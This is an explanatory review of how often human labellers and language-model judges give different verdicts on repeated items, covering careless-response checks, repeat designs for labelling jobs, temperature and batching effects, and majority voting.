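The experts were presumably trying to answer correctly, but some people who take online surveys for money are not. Lowman, Wood and Harms (2017), in *Response Speed and Response Consistency as Mutually Validating Indicators of Data Quality*, found that consistency drops dramatically when people spend less than one second on each item. They also found that careless answers often raise the correlations between questions, so researchers may find relationships that don't exist.

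Following this work, Wood and colleagues excluded people who answered faster than one item per second, or whose two sets of answers correlated below 0.25. In the study with 138 questions between the repeats, these rules removed 67 of 410 participants. They applied the consistency rule only to repeats within a single session, because careful people may also change their answers over a longer gap. Removing inconsistent people makes the remaining group look more consistent, so anyone who uses such a rule should report self-agreement both before and after the exclusions.

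No single check catches every careless respondent. DeSimone and Harms (2017) applied several checks to 307 people in an online sample and found that the checks mostly flagged different people. Someone who gives the same answer to every question will look perfectly consistent on exact repeats. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* describes a simple way to detect this by finding each person's longest run of identical answers.

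The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) has one scale for detecting random answers and another for detecting indiscriminate agreement. The MMPI-2 version asks people to mark 567 statements as true or false. Its inconsistency scales use pairs of different statements rather than exact repeats. The paired statements are often far apart, and their answers should fit together.

The Variable Response Inconsistency scale, or VRIN, is a check for random answers. Suppose one statement is "I usually sleep well" and a much later one is "I rarely have trouble sleeping". Someone who marks one true and the other false has probably contradicted themselves. The VRIN score is the number of such contradictions across many pairs. Scorers traditionally treat the test as invalid if this score is at least three standard deviations above the average for a reference group. The cut-off is this high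 because no two statements mean exactly the same thing, so careful people also produce some contradictions.

The True Response Inconsistency scale, or TRIN, is meant to identify people who agree or disagree with everything. It uses only pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I dislike parties". The scorer counts the pairs in which the person marked both statements true, subtracts the number in which they marked both false, and adds a constant to avoid negative scores. An unusually high score suggests indiscriminate agreement, and an unusually low one indiscriminate disagreement.

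The table shows typical results for a simplified test with 20 pairs of similar statements and 20 pairs of opposed ones:

| Respondent | Contradictions on similar pairs | Opposed pairs, both "true" | Opposed pairs, both "false" | "True" pairs minus "false" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always marks "true" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Always marks "false" | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

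The coin-tosser contradicts themselves on half of the similar pairs but has the same TRIN-style score as the careful reader, because the two kinds of contradiction cancel out. The person who always marks "true" never contradicts themselves on the similar pairs, which is better than the careful reader does, but has the highest possible score on the opposed pairs. A test with only one of the scales would miss one of these people. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used TRIN to exclude a language model that had answered "true" 96% of the time.

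### Planting repeats in a labelling job

None of these studies establishes the right gap for preference pairs. Two chatbot replies to an unusual question are probably easier to recognise than a short statement about personality, so 12 minutes may be too short. Waiting longer seems to do little harm, since the fingerprint examiners' self-agreement was only 2.5 points lower after seven months than after about a week. If a labeller has a week to judge 500 pairs, the manager could pick pairs from the first two days and repeat them on the last two. The instructions should stay the same all week, since new ones may give the labeller a good reason to change an answer.

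If labellers do the whole job in one session, the manager can vary the gap, showing some copies after 50 other pairs and some after 300. Higher self-agreement at the shorter gap may mean that labellers are remembering their answers. One labeller will not see enough repeats for this comparison, so the manager needs to combine results from the whole team. At the end, the manager can also ask labellers whether they recognised any pairs.

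The rest of the batch serves as filler, so no extra items are needed. But batches often contain several pairs of responses to the same prompt, and these could act as reminders, as similar documents seem to have done for the TREC assessors. The manager should therefore keep other pairs with the same prompt out of the stretch between an original and its copy. The manager should also randomise which pairs come just before each copy, since labellers may tend to repeat their last verdict. The copy should look like any other item, with a new identification number, and labellers should not be able to scroll back. They can know that the job includes checks, but not which items are the checks.

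The repeats should include both easy and hard pairs. A random selection will usually include both, and labellers can rate the difficulty of each pair as they go, as the fingerprint examiners did. The manager can then report self-agreement separately for easy and hard pairs. Ulery and colleagues likewise reported results separately for pairs of prints from the same finger and pairs from different fingers, because an overall figure would have depended on how many pairs of each type they had chosen.

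Giving several labellers some of the same repeated pairs also helps. If most of them change their verdicts on one pair, the responses may be close in quality or the instructions unclear, and the manager should look at the pair before blaming the labellers.

Some of the repeats should show the two responses in the opposite order, to expose labellers who always press "A". With 40 repeats, the manager might leave 20 unchanged and swap the order in the other 20. A labeller choosing at random will prefer the same response as before in about half of each group.

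Swapping doesn't work when labellers judge one response at a time, but questions with opposite wording can serve the same purpose. A labeller might see "Does this reply contain dangerous advice?" in one showing and "Is all the advice in this reply safe to follow?" in the other. Someone who answers "yes" to everything will contradict themselves. The manager should try out the two questions on careful readers first, because a labeller who misreads one of them may also contradict themselves.

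Response times provide a separate check. The one-second limit comes from short survey items and is far too low for reading two long replies. A manager with enough repeats can group them by how long labellers spent on each one and find the time below which self-agreement drops. Labellers who often work faster than that are worth reviewing, even if their repeats match.

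## How often do human labellers contradict themselves?

Very few projects give the same labeller repeated items, so the figures come from a few small studies. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found 56 papers that did this among more than 80,000. More than half of these concern machine translation, and only one deals with abusive language. Fifteen don't give enough detail to tell how long labellers waited before a repeat. In most of the others, the repeat came in the same session as the original, when labellers may still have remembered their answers.

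### Labels for short texts

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own test, asking crowdworkers to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks and to label the same texts again two weeks later. The workers decided whether some texts were offensive and whether the sentiment of others was positive, negative or objective. In the entailment task, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether a word referred to anything, as "it" does in "I lost it" but not in "it is raining". Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished both rounds of every task.

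| Task | Possible labels | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement with another worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The workers contradicted themselves about 26% of the time, more than three-quarters as often as two different workers disagreed (about 33%).

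The rates are probably worse than they would be for ordinary texts, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier labellers had disagreed. Fingerprint examiners also contradicted themselves most on pairs that examiners disagreed about. But an earlier study of hate speech, which had a similar gap and used workers from the same website, found very similar self-agreement.

The researchers hoped to learn why people disagree by comparing how often they agreed with each other and with themselves. If a text is a matter of opinion, people should differ from each other but stick to their own answers. If it is ambiguous, they should also change their own answers. To test this, two specialists read the texts that had produced disagreement and sorted them into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The specialists often disagreed about where a text belonged, and the categories they settled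 on did not explain the agreement rates. So a manager who finds low self-agreement on an item can't yet use these two rates to tell what is wrong with it.

### Choosing between two chatbot replies

The test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to the work that produces training data for reward models. Participants compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both replies but had facts about the participant's life for only one of them. The researchers kept 15 of up to 100 pairs per person, choosing those in which the facts changed the reply most. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in all.

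| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Self-agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals in the table are wide but still too narrow, because they treat the 75 comparisons as independent. Each person supplied seven or eight on average, so one or two erratic people could have lowered the overall rate noticeably. The gap between strong and slight preferences may also be due to chance, since a gap this large would appear in roughly one study in six even if both kinds were equally stable. A real difference is plausible, though, because fingerprint examiners were also less likely to repeat decisions they had found difficult.

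Some of the 32% that didn't match may not have been reversals. People had preferred one reply in all 75 comparisons the first time, but on the repeat they could also answer "about the same", which counted as a mismatch. They gave that answer 18% of the time in the study's main data. Someone who used it equally often on the repeats but otherwise chose at random would match their earlier preference about 41% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with only two answers. The formula that converts 68% self-agreement into a 20% departure rate assumes two possible answers, so it is only approximate here.

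These participants had good reason to have settled preferences, because they had asked the questions themselves and one of the replies drew on their own lives. The researchers had also picked pairs with large differences, but two replies can differ a lot and still be about equally good, so the pairs may not have been easy to judge.

### Scores out of 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

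To find repeats, the researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then looked for pairs of prompts with very similar embeddings that the same person had rated. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1, and the researchers required at least 0.9 in PRISM. They lowered this threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

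By this rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rate per person was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Unlike the pooled rates above, the median gives each person equal weight, however many pairs they contributed. This difference in weighting hardly matters in PluriHarms, because about 100 people contributed around seven pairs each.

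The PRISM figures are much further apart, probably because they describe different sets of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity cut-off, the researchers found that 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. PRISM's reported average difference of 23.7 points also fits this larger set better. If only a fifth of pairs were 15 or more points apart, those pairs would have to differ by about 60 points on average to produce that overall average.

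Neither PRISM figure is a flip rate for exact duplicates. The researchers matched prompts, so the two replies in a pair could differ, and a person who gives a good reply 80 and a poor one 40 hasn't contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. Calculating a flip rate would also require the number of pairs with identical replies that received similar scores.

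The PluriHarms inconsistency rate of 35.7% (240 of 673 pairs of scores) also includes some reasonable differences. The scores come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that three of these made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about pupils. Scoring the second prompt much higher is reasonable, but it counts as inconsistent. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, the higher score went to the prompt the researchers judged more harmful.

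The three pairs with equivalent prompts are a fairer test. People's scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. These pairs are still only near-duplicates, so some people may have been reacting to differences in wording.

The researchers also examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. The most extreme example is the greeting that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100. Those scores form three pairs, each more than 15 points apart, so the greeting may account for three of the 44 cases.

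The 57% applies only to the 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores were at least 15 points apart. It doesn't measure how often all repeated ratings reflect no opinion, since repeats that received similar scores were left out. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes.

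### A few bad labellers?

Abercrombie and colleagues found that their workers all had very similar self-agreement. This suggests that a handful of careless people didn't cause most of the contradictions, so removing the least consistent workers probably wouldn't solve the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured self-consistency less directly for PluriHarms. They grouped prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a group with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. People ranged continuously from low to high variation, with no separate cluster of bad labellers. Age, education, income, political views and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation. But prompts about the same type of harm can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful labeller may reasonably score them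 differently.

### Why the figures differ

The raters in the study by Qiu and colleagues look much more consistent. When they rated the similarity of two chatbot responses a second time, with the order swapped, their ratings never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. The order shouldn't matter, because two responses are equally similar either way.

Part of the contrast comes from the method of counting. The raters gave exactly the same number in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, or 67% to 79%. A one-point change on a 1-to-5 scale covers as much of the range as a 25-point change on a 0-to-100 scale, which Ghafouri and colleagues would have counted as inconsistent. But a person torn between 3 and 4 may switch after a tiny change of mind, which might appear on a 0-to-100 scale as a move from 62 to 63.

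The table compares the match rates with those that random answers would produce:

| Judgment | What counts as a match | Match rate | Match rate for random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for a short text | Same label | 69% to 81% | 33% to 50% |
| Better of two replies | Same reply preferred | 68% | 41% |
| Similarity of two replies, from 1 to 5 | Same number | 67% to 79% | 20% |
| Harm of a reworded request, from 0 to 100 | Within 15 points | 71% | 28% |

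The last column assumes that random answers fall evenly across the labels or the scale, except that 18% of answers about the better reply are "about the same". The match rates are close together partly by coincidence, since each study counted matches differently. Allowing for chance, the similarity raters were more consistent than the people who chose between replies.

One likely reason is that the tasks differ. Someone rating similarity only has to compare two texts on the screen, while someone choosing the better reply also has to decide how much length, tone and personal detail matter, and may weigh them differently three days later.

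The gap between an item and its repeat may matter too. The similarity raters could see a repeat after as few as 12 other items, when they might still remember their rating. Two of the 56 papers in the review by Abercrombie and colleagues tested different gaps, and both found that people became less consistent as the gap grew. One tested gaps from a few minutes to a few days, and the other tested gaps of one week, two weeks and a month. Time had much smaller effects on personality questionnaires and fingerprint comparisons, so its effect probably depends on the task.

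The labellers also differed between studies. The eight similarity raters passed nearly all of their attention checks. Abercrombie and colleagues used crowdworkers with good approval records, but they acknowledge that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency. Nearly half of their workers dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left. No study has varied the task, scale, gap and labellers separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

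### When a changed answer is an improvement

None of the 56 papers raised the possibility that a labeller might have a good reason to change an answer. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied one such reason, learning on the job. Their 25 labellers read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person used. Ten labellers were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on about 175 others, and then labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

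On average, the labellers kept 65% of their original labels for a technique. Krippendorff's alpha between a person's two rounds averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for the others. The total number of technique labels only fell from 1,821 to 1,816, so people added about as many labels as they dropped.

The most common of these changes was from "liking", a rather vague category, to the more specific "labeling". Use of "labeling" rose by 46%, and use of "liking" fell by 25%. Random inconsistency would have moved labels in both directions about equally, so the labellers probably came to understand the categories differently.

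The new understanding seems to have been better. In the second round, people usually described the consequences of giving in to the influence in more detail, and experts listed an average of 3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3. Labellers also worked faster and felt more confident.

The researchers then tested whether labels from the second round were more useful than those from the first as examples for a language model. They gave the model 30 labelled dialogues and had it label the dialogues from the middle two weeks. The overlap between its labels and the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.521 with first-round examples and 0.536 with second-round examples. With only three examples, the difference almost disappeared.

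This is weak evidence that the later labels were more accurate. The same people had labelled the test dialogues after the first round and after a session in which the researchers answered their questions. The later labels may match the test labels better only because everyone had settled into the same habits, good or bad. Agreement between different labellers barely rose, from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327.

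Learning probably doesn't explain most of the non-experts' changes either. They changed more labels than the experts did but showed fewer signs of improvement, so much of their inconsistency may have been noise.

A manager can check for signs of learning by seeing whether labellers' answers mostly change in the same direction. If they do, and an expert prefers the later answers, the manager should keep those answers and have the early part of the batch labelled again. Treating every change as an error would penalise the labellers who had learned the most.

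### Stable boundaries, shifting labels

A labeller can also be consistent about one part of a judgment and inconsistent about another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven story functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart.

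The expert was fairly consistent about where segments began, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth. For the functions, kappa was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had invented these categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement.

In two of the myths, the expert's readings placed the start of the same function one step apart about twice as often as expected by chance. The readings were therefore similar overall even where the labels on a particular line differed. Shvets designed the test for this pattern after noticing it. The results also come from a single reader, so they may not apply to other people.

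Labellers who check chatbot replies for faults may also pick out the same bad sentence both times but call it "misleading" one week and "inaccurate" the next. If they mark the sentence and name the fault in separate steps, the manager can measure self-agreement for each step. A labeller who reliably finds the bad sentence but keeps changing its label may only need clearer definitions.

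## How often do model judges change their verdict on the same item?

A model judge normally has access only to the text of the current request, so its earlier verdicts on a pair can't influence later ones. Researchers can therefore repeat an item immediately, even 50 times in a row, without hiding the copies among other items. This works only if each item is sent in its own call. If a single request contains a long list of pairs, the judge has access to the first copy when it judges the second.

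A model judge changes its verdict on the same item because of random sampling, the hardware that runs the model, or updates to the model, not because of memory, tiredness or learning.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token.

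Suppose a judge has to answer "A" or "B", and "A" scores one point higher. At temperature 1.0, the judge answers "A" 73% of the time, and two calls on the same item agree 61% of the time. At temperature 0.5, those figures rise to 88% and 79%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer should always be "A".

Many judges write an explanation before their verdict, which leaves more room for chance. One different word near the start can lead to a different argument and a different winner.

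Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimated how much of the variation comes from temperature. Twelve judges scored student essays at least three times each at temperature 0.7, and 11 of them also scored a sample repeatedly at temperature 0. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance in repeated scores, depending on the judge. At temperature 0, one judge gave each essay the same score every time, but others still varied.

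### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

The remaining variation can arise as follows:

1. To score the tokens, the computer adds up very long lists of numbers and rounds the running total as it goes.
2. Because of the rounding, the order of the additions matters slightly. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.
3. A provider's servers process requests from many customers together, in batches. The size of the batch can change how the software splits up the additions, so the same request may get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.
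4. These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one comes first.
5. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single changed token can alter the rest of the explanation and the verdict.

Some software avoids the third step by doing the additions in the same way whatever the batch size. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tried it on a server they controlled. They had the judge rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, then repeated identical requests. The two rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server had no other work, and 89.3% of the time when it was handling eight other streams of requests. These figures exclude replies in the wrong format.

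The special software therefore did not guarantee identical answers, even on a quiet server. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on one type of hardware. They showed that a busy server can cause this much disagreement, but they can't tell whether batching also causes it on commercial services.

### Model updates and stored answers

A provider can also change the model or the software behind a model name. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that providers sometimes do this without notice. Even an announced update can grade differently from the previous version. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If a provider made a change like that halfway through a repeat test, the judge would look inconsistent even if each version always agreed with itself.

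Stored responses can inflate self-agreement. To save money, some evaluation software keeps each response and returns it when the same request is repeated. The second verdict is then a copy of the first, so self-agreement is 100% however erratic the judge is. Norman and colleagues turned off this response caching for their repeat tests. Providers may also store their processing of a prompt to save time, but this doesn't affect the test because the model still writes a new answer.

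### Repeats with sampling switched on

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of three open-weight judge models three times at temperature 0.6. One of their tests used 761 items from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which a grader picks the better of two chatbots or calls a tie. Krippendorff's alpha, which here measures agreement between a model's runs after correcting for chance, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3.

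Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of items. On each of the other items, at most one of the three pairs of runs could match, so two runs agreed on between 61% and 74% of items on average. The people who chose between the same two chatbot replies twice, three days apart, agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which is within that range, but they were judging different material.

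The same judges were more consistent when they only had to mark whether a summary contradicted its source article. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent about fluency. A single consistency figure for a judge therefore means little unless we know which task it was measured on.

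*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer items and many more repeats. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at temperature 1.0. They could choose either answer or a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other.

Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict on that task. It resembles the departure rate, e, so it is lower than the share of repeated pairs that don't match. Across all 29 tasks, the mean flip rate was about one in seven, but two trials of the same task probably disagreed about a fifth of the time.

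The definition also explains how one task could have a flip rate of 56%. With two possible verdicts, the rate can't exceed 50%, because the less common verdict can't make up more than half the trials. With three, it can reach 66%. On this task, the most common verdict came up in 22 of 50 trials, and the other 28 were split between the other two verdicts.

Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers each time, so the trials weren't all exact duplicates, and some flips may be reactions to the order. The answers were also close in quality by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges would probably have flipped less often on an ordinary batch.

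The flips were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. One judge never flipped on eight others, and the other never flipped on ten. The judges were more like Tom, who is certain about some items and guesses on others, than like Priya, who is equally unreliable on all items. Tasks that tested knowledge had flip rates below 5%, and many of the tasks with high flip rates involved coding, writing or reasoning.

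The two judges also scored each answer on its own 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. About 45% of the variance in the scores was noise, and this share was high partly because nearly all the answers were good. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which was larger than the average gap between the two answers (0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other).

This kind of noise does less harm when the items differ a lot. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times each at each of three temperatures. The responses had three widely spaced levels of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the correlation between a response's average score and its true level stayed at about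 0.88.

### Repeats at temperature 0

Some evaluators use a high temperature without knowing it. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source program from Japan's AI Safety Institute for testing the safety of AI systems. The program asked a judge for a pass or fail verdict without specifying a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some borderline items split almost evenly, which a single run would not have shown.

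Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. Verdicts on one or two of seven items near the pass/fail boundary still changed, even when Tamba also restricted the judge to the most likely token. Because these items were all borderline, the result doesn't show how often the judge's verdicts change overall. Tamba notes that two newer judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer accept a temperature setting. For judges like these, repeated calls are the main way to find out how much the verdicts vary.

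When Yagubyan repeated each comparison ten times at temperature 0, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50%.

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test, with 16 judges from several companies, the newest released in March 2026. Each judge assessed the same items three to five times at temperature 0. The researchers turned off reasoning, or kept it to a minimum, in models that normally reason before answering. Mean alpha was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items with known correct answers. The means were almost identical in an appendix analysis that included a seventeenth judge.

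Consistency varied more between judges than these averages suggest, from 0.89 to 0.99 on MT-Bench and from 0.84 to 0.98 on JudgeBench. High consistency wasn't a sign of good judgment, since the most consistent judge, Qwen 3 8B, had the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues did not test judges with reasoning switched on, which many people use and which may change their verdicts more often.

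### A severe test

Zhu and Zhang originally wanted to know whether a judge could tell from part of a solution whether the final answer would be right. Before each test, they preregistered the minimum consistency the judge had to reach. The judge fell below that minimum in both attempts, so they never tested their original question.

In the first attempt, another model wrote four solutions to each arithmetic problem. The judge saw part or all of each solution and gave a probability that its final answer was correct. The researchers ranked the four solutions by these probabilities, repeated the process soon afterwards and compared the two rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required, and 29 of the 31 usable sets of solutions fell short.

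The judge's probabilities had hardly moved, with a median change of less than 0.01. The rankings changed because the solutions were almost tied. In a typical set, the probabilities of the two closest solutions differed by about 0.0000000003, so even slight noise could reverse their order. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, which left little to rank. Zhu and Zhang attribute this to their choice of problems. The 0.40 therefore shouldn't be read as typical of judges that compare clearly different answers.

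In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten solutions at once. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and repeated them unchanged at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, but only 78% were. This standard was also strict, because a ranking of ten contains 45 pairs and a change in any pair counts as a failure. In half of the 22 changed rankings, the only difference was that two neighbouring solutions swapped places. The judge kept the same first choice in 95% of the rankings and put 98.6% of the pairs in the same order.

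They then tested whether the one-day gap had made any difference by giving the judge the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. Rankings from the same day matched 80.5% of the time and rankings from different days 80.0% of the time (both medians). Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. Unlike with people, waiting longer between repeats made no difference, at least over days. The same test on models from four providers gave same-day medians from 74% to 88%, so the inconsistency was not limited to one company's models.

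### Comparing the studies

| Study | Judgment | Temperature | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Better of two conversations, or a tie | 0.6 | Alpha over three runs | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Norman and colleagues | Better of two conversations, or a tie | 0 | Alpha over three to five runs | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Yagubyan | Better of two close answers, or a tie | 1.0 | Trials that differ from the most common verdict | 13% to 14% |
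| Yagubyan | Better of two close answers, or a tie | 0 | Trials that differ from the most common verdict | 3% to 8% |
| Zhu and Zhang | Order of ten solutions | 0 | Identical rankings a day later | 78% |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare, because both studies used MT-Bench and alpha. Better models explain little of the gap between their results, because Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.27 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, while its close relative Llama 3.3 70B had 0.95 in Norman and colleagues' test. Temperature probably explains much of the gap, as it did when Yagubyan changed the temperature and kept the judges and tasks the same.

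Reasoning may explain some of the rest. Haldar and Hockenmaier's prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, and two of their three judges were reasoning models. Norman and colleagues kept built-in reasoning to a minimum. The two studies also used different selections of MT-Bench items, and they may have calculated alpha differently. Haldar and Hockenmaier counted a change from one chatbot to a tie as a smaller disagreement than a change to the other chatbot. Nobody has run the same judges on the same items with and without reasoning, so the size of reasoning's effect is unknown.

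Model judges are less consistent on harder items at every temperature, as human graders were. The judges in Norman and colleagues' test were slightly less consistent on the harder benchmark, the flips Yagubyan found were concentrated in about half of the tasks, and Zhu and Zhang's rankings broke down where the solutions were nearly tied.

### Does a majority vote help?

The usual remedy is to call the judge several times on each item and take the most common verdict. The more evenly the judge's verdicts split on an item, the more calls it takes to find its usual verdict reliably. If a judge gives its less common verdict on 20% of calls, a majority of 11 calls will give that verdict only about 1% of the time. If the judge splits 55 to 45, a majority of 11 will give the less common verdict about 37% of the time.

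Yagubyan measured how many calls it takes to find the judge's usual verdict by drawing smaller samples from the trials and comparing their majority with the majority of all 50. One call matched the full majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three calls on average, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and 50 calls were too few for 95%. Yagubyan describes the verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect, but nobody had established which answers were better, so the majority verdict may itself be wrong.

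Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the votes on the summaries with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the summaries that contradict their source and those that don't.

| Judge | One run at temperature 0.6 | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

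Taking the majority verdict from three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Switching sampling off made each judge repeatable but slightly less accurate than an average single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier see this as a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but the losses were no larger than the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. The gain from voting is better supported, because for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 the majority verdict was more accurate than the best of the three single runs.

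Voting can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. Sunkavalli's judges were already fairly consistent, and none needed more than two calls to reach a reliability of 0.80. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it, and averaging more calls would only measure each judge's bias more precisely. Sunkavalli also compared each judge's error with the difference between two trained human raters on four sets of English essays, and the best judge's error was smaller on only one set. Once a judge's scores are stable, money is better spent on checking it against some human scores than on more calls.

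Repeated voting also cannot find the right order for solutions that are truly tied, so the sensible result is to record a tie. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design that estimated each probability in their first test from up to 500 separate yes-or-no answers, which would have taken 748,000 calls. It failed to reach the required correlation of 0.90 in all 500 simulations.

Combining whole rankings worked better in another of their simulations. Each solution received points for its position in every ranking, and the totals determined the final order. Two final orders made from three calls each were identical 94% of the time, and two made from nine calls each were identical 99.9% of the time. The simulation used the noise they measured on one provider's service, so other services may need more calls.

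The cost grows with the number of calls. Judging 500 pairs takes 1,500 calls for a majority of three and 5,500 for a majority of 11. With only two possible verdicts, a manager can make the third call only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. If the first two verdicts match for 80% of pairs, this takes about 1,100 calls instead of 1,500 and gives the same results.

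The manager should choose the number of calls and the voting rule before seeing any results. Otherwise the manager may be tempted to keep calling the judge until it gives a convenient answer. If ties are allowed, the rule must also cover the case where three calls give three different verdicts.

Measuring a judge's consistency costs much less than collecting several votes on every item. Zhu and Zhang's 100 next-day repeats cost about 0.30 yuan, or a few US cents. A manager could first repeat a random sample of items, then pay for extra votes only if the judge is unstable. Yagubyan suggests screening each item with five to ten calls, then using 20 to 50 on the unclear ones, but few teams could afford that for a large set of training labels.

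### What to record

A repeat test is hard to interpret without a record of how the judge was running. The record should include:

- the model name in the request, the model name that came back with each response, and the date and time
- the temperature and any other sampling settings, including defaults
- whether reasoning was on, and how much the judge could write
- the full prompt, with the order of the responses
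- whether response caching was off
- the number of calls per item, the voting rule, and the treatment of ties and unreadable answers
- for a judge on the team's own server, the hardware, the software version and how busy the server was

A provider may not apply the settings it receives. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a service behaved differently from its documentation, including one model that wrote 39 times more than the limit they had set. Another provider rejected temperature 0 and accepted only 0.6. A few trial calls can reveal such problems before the real test.

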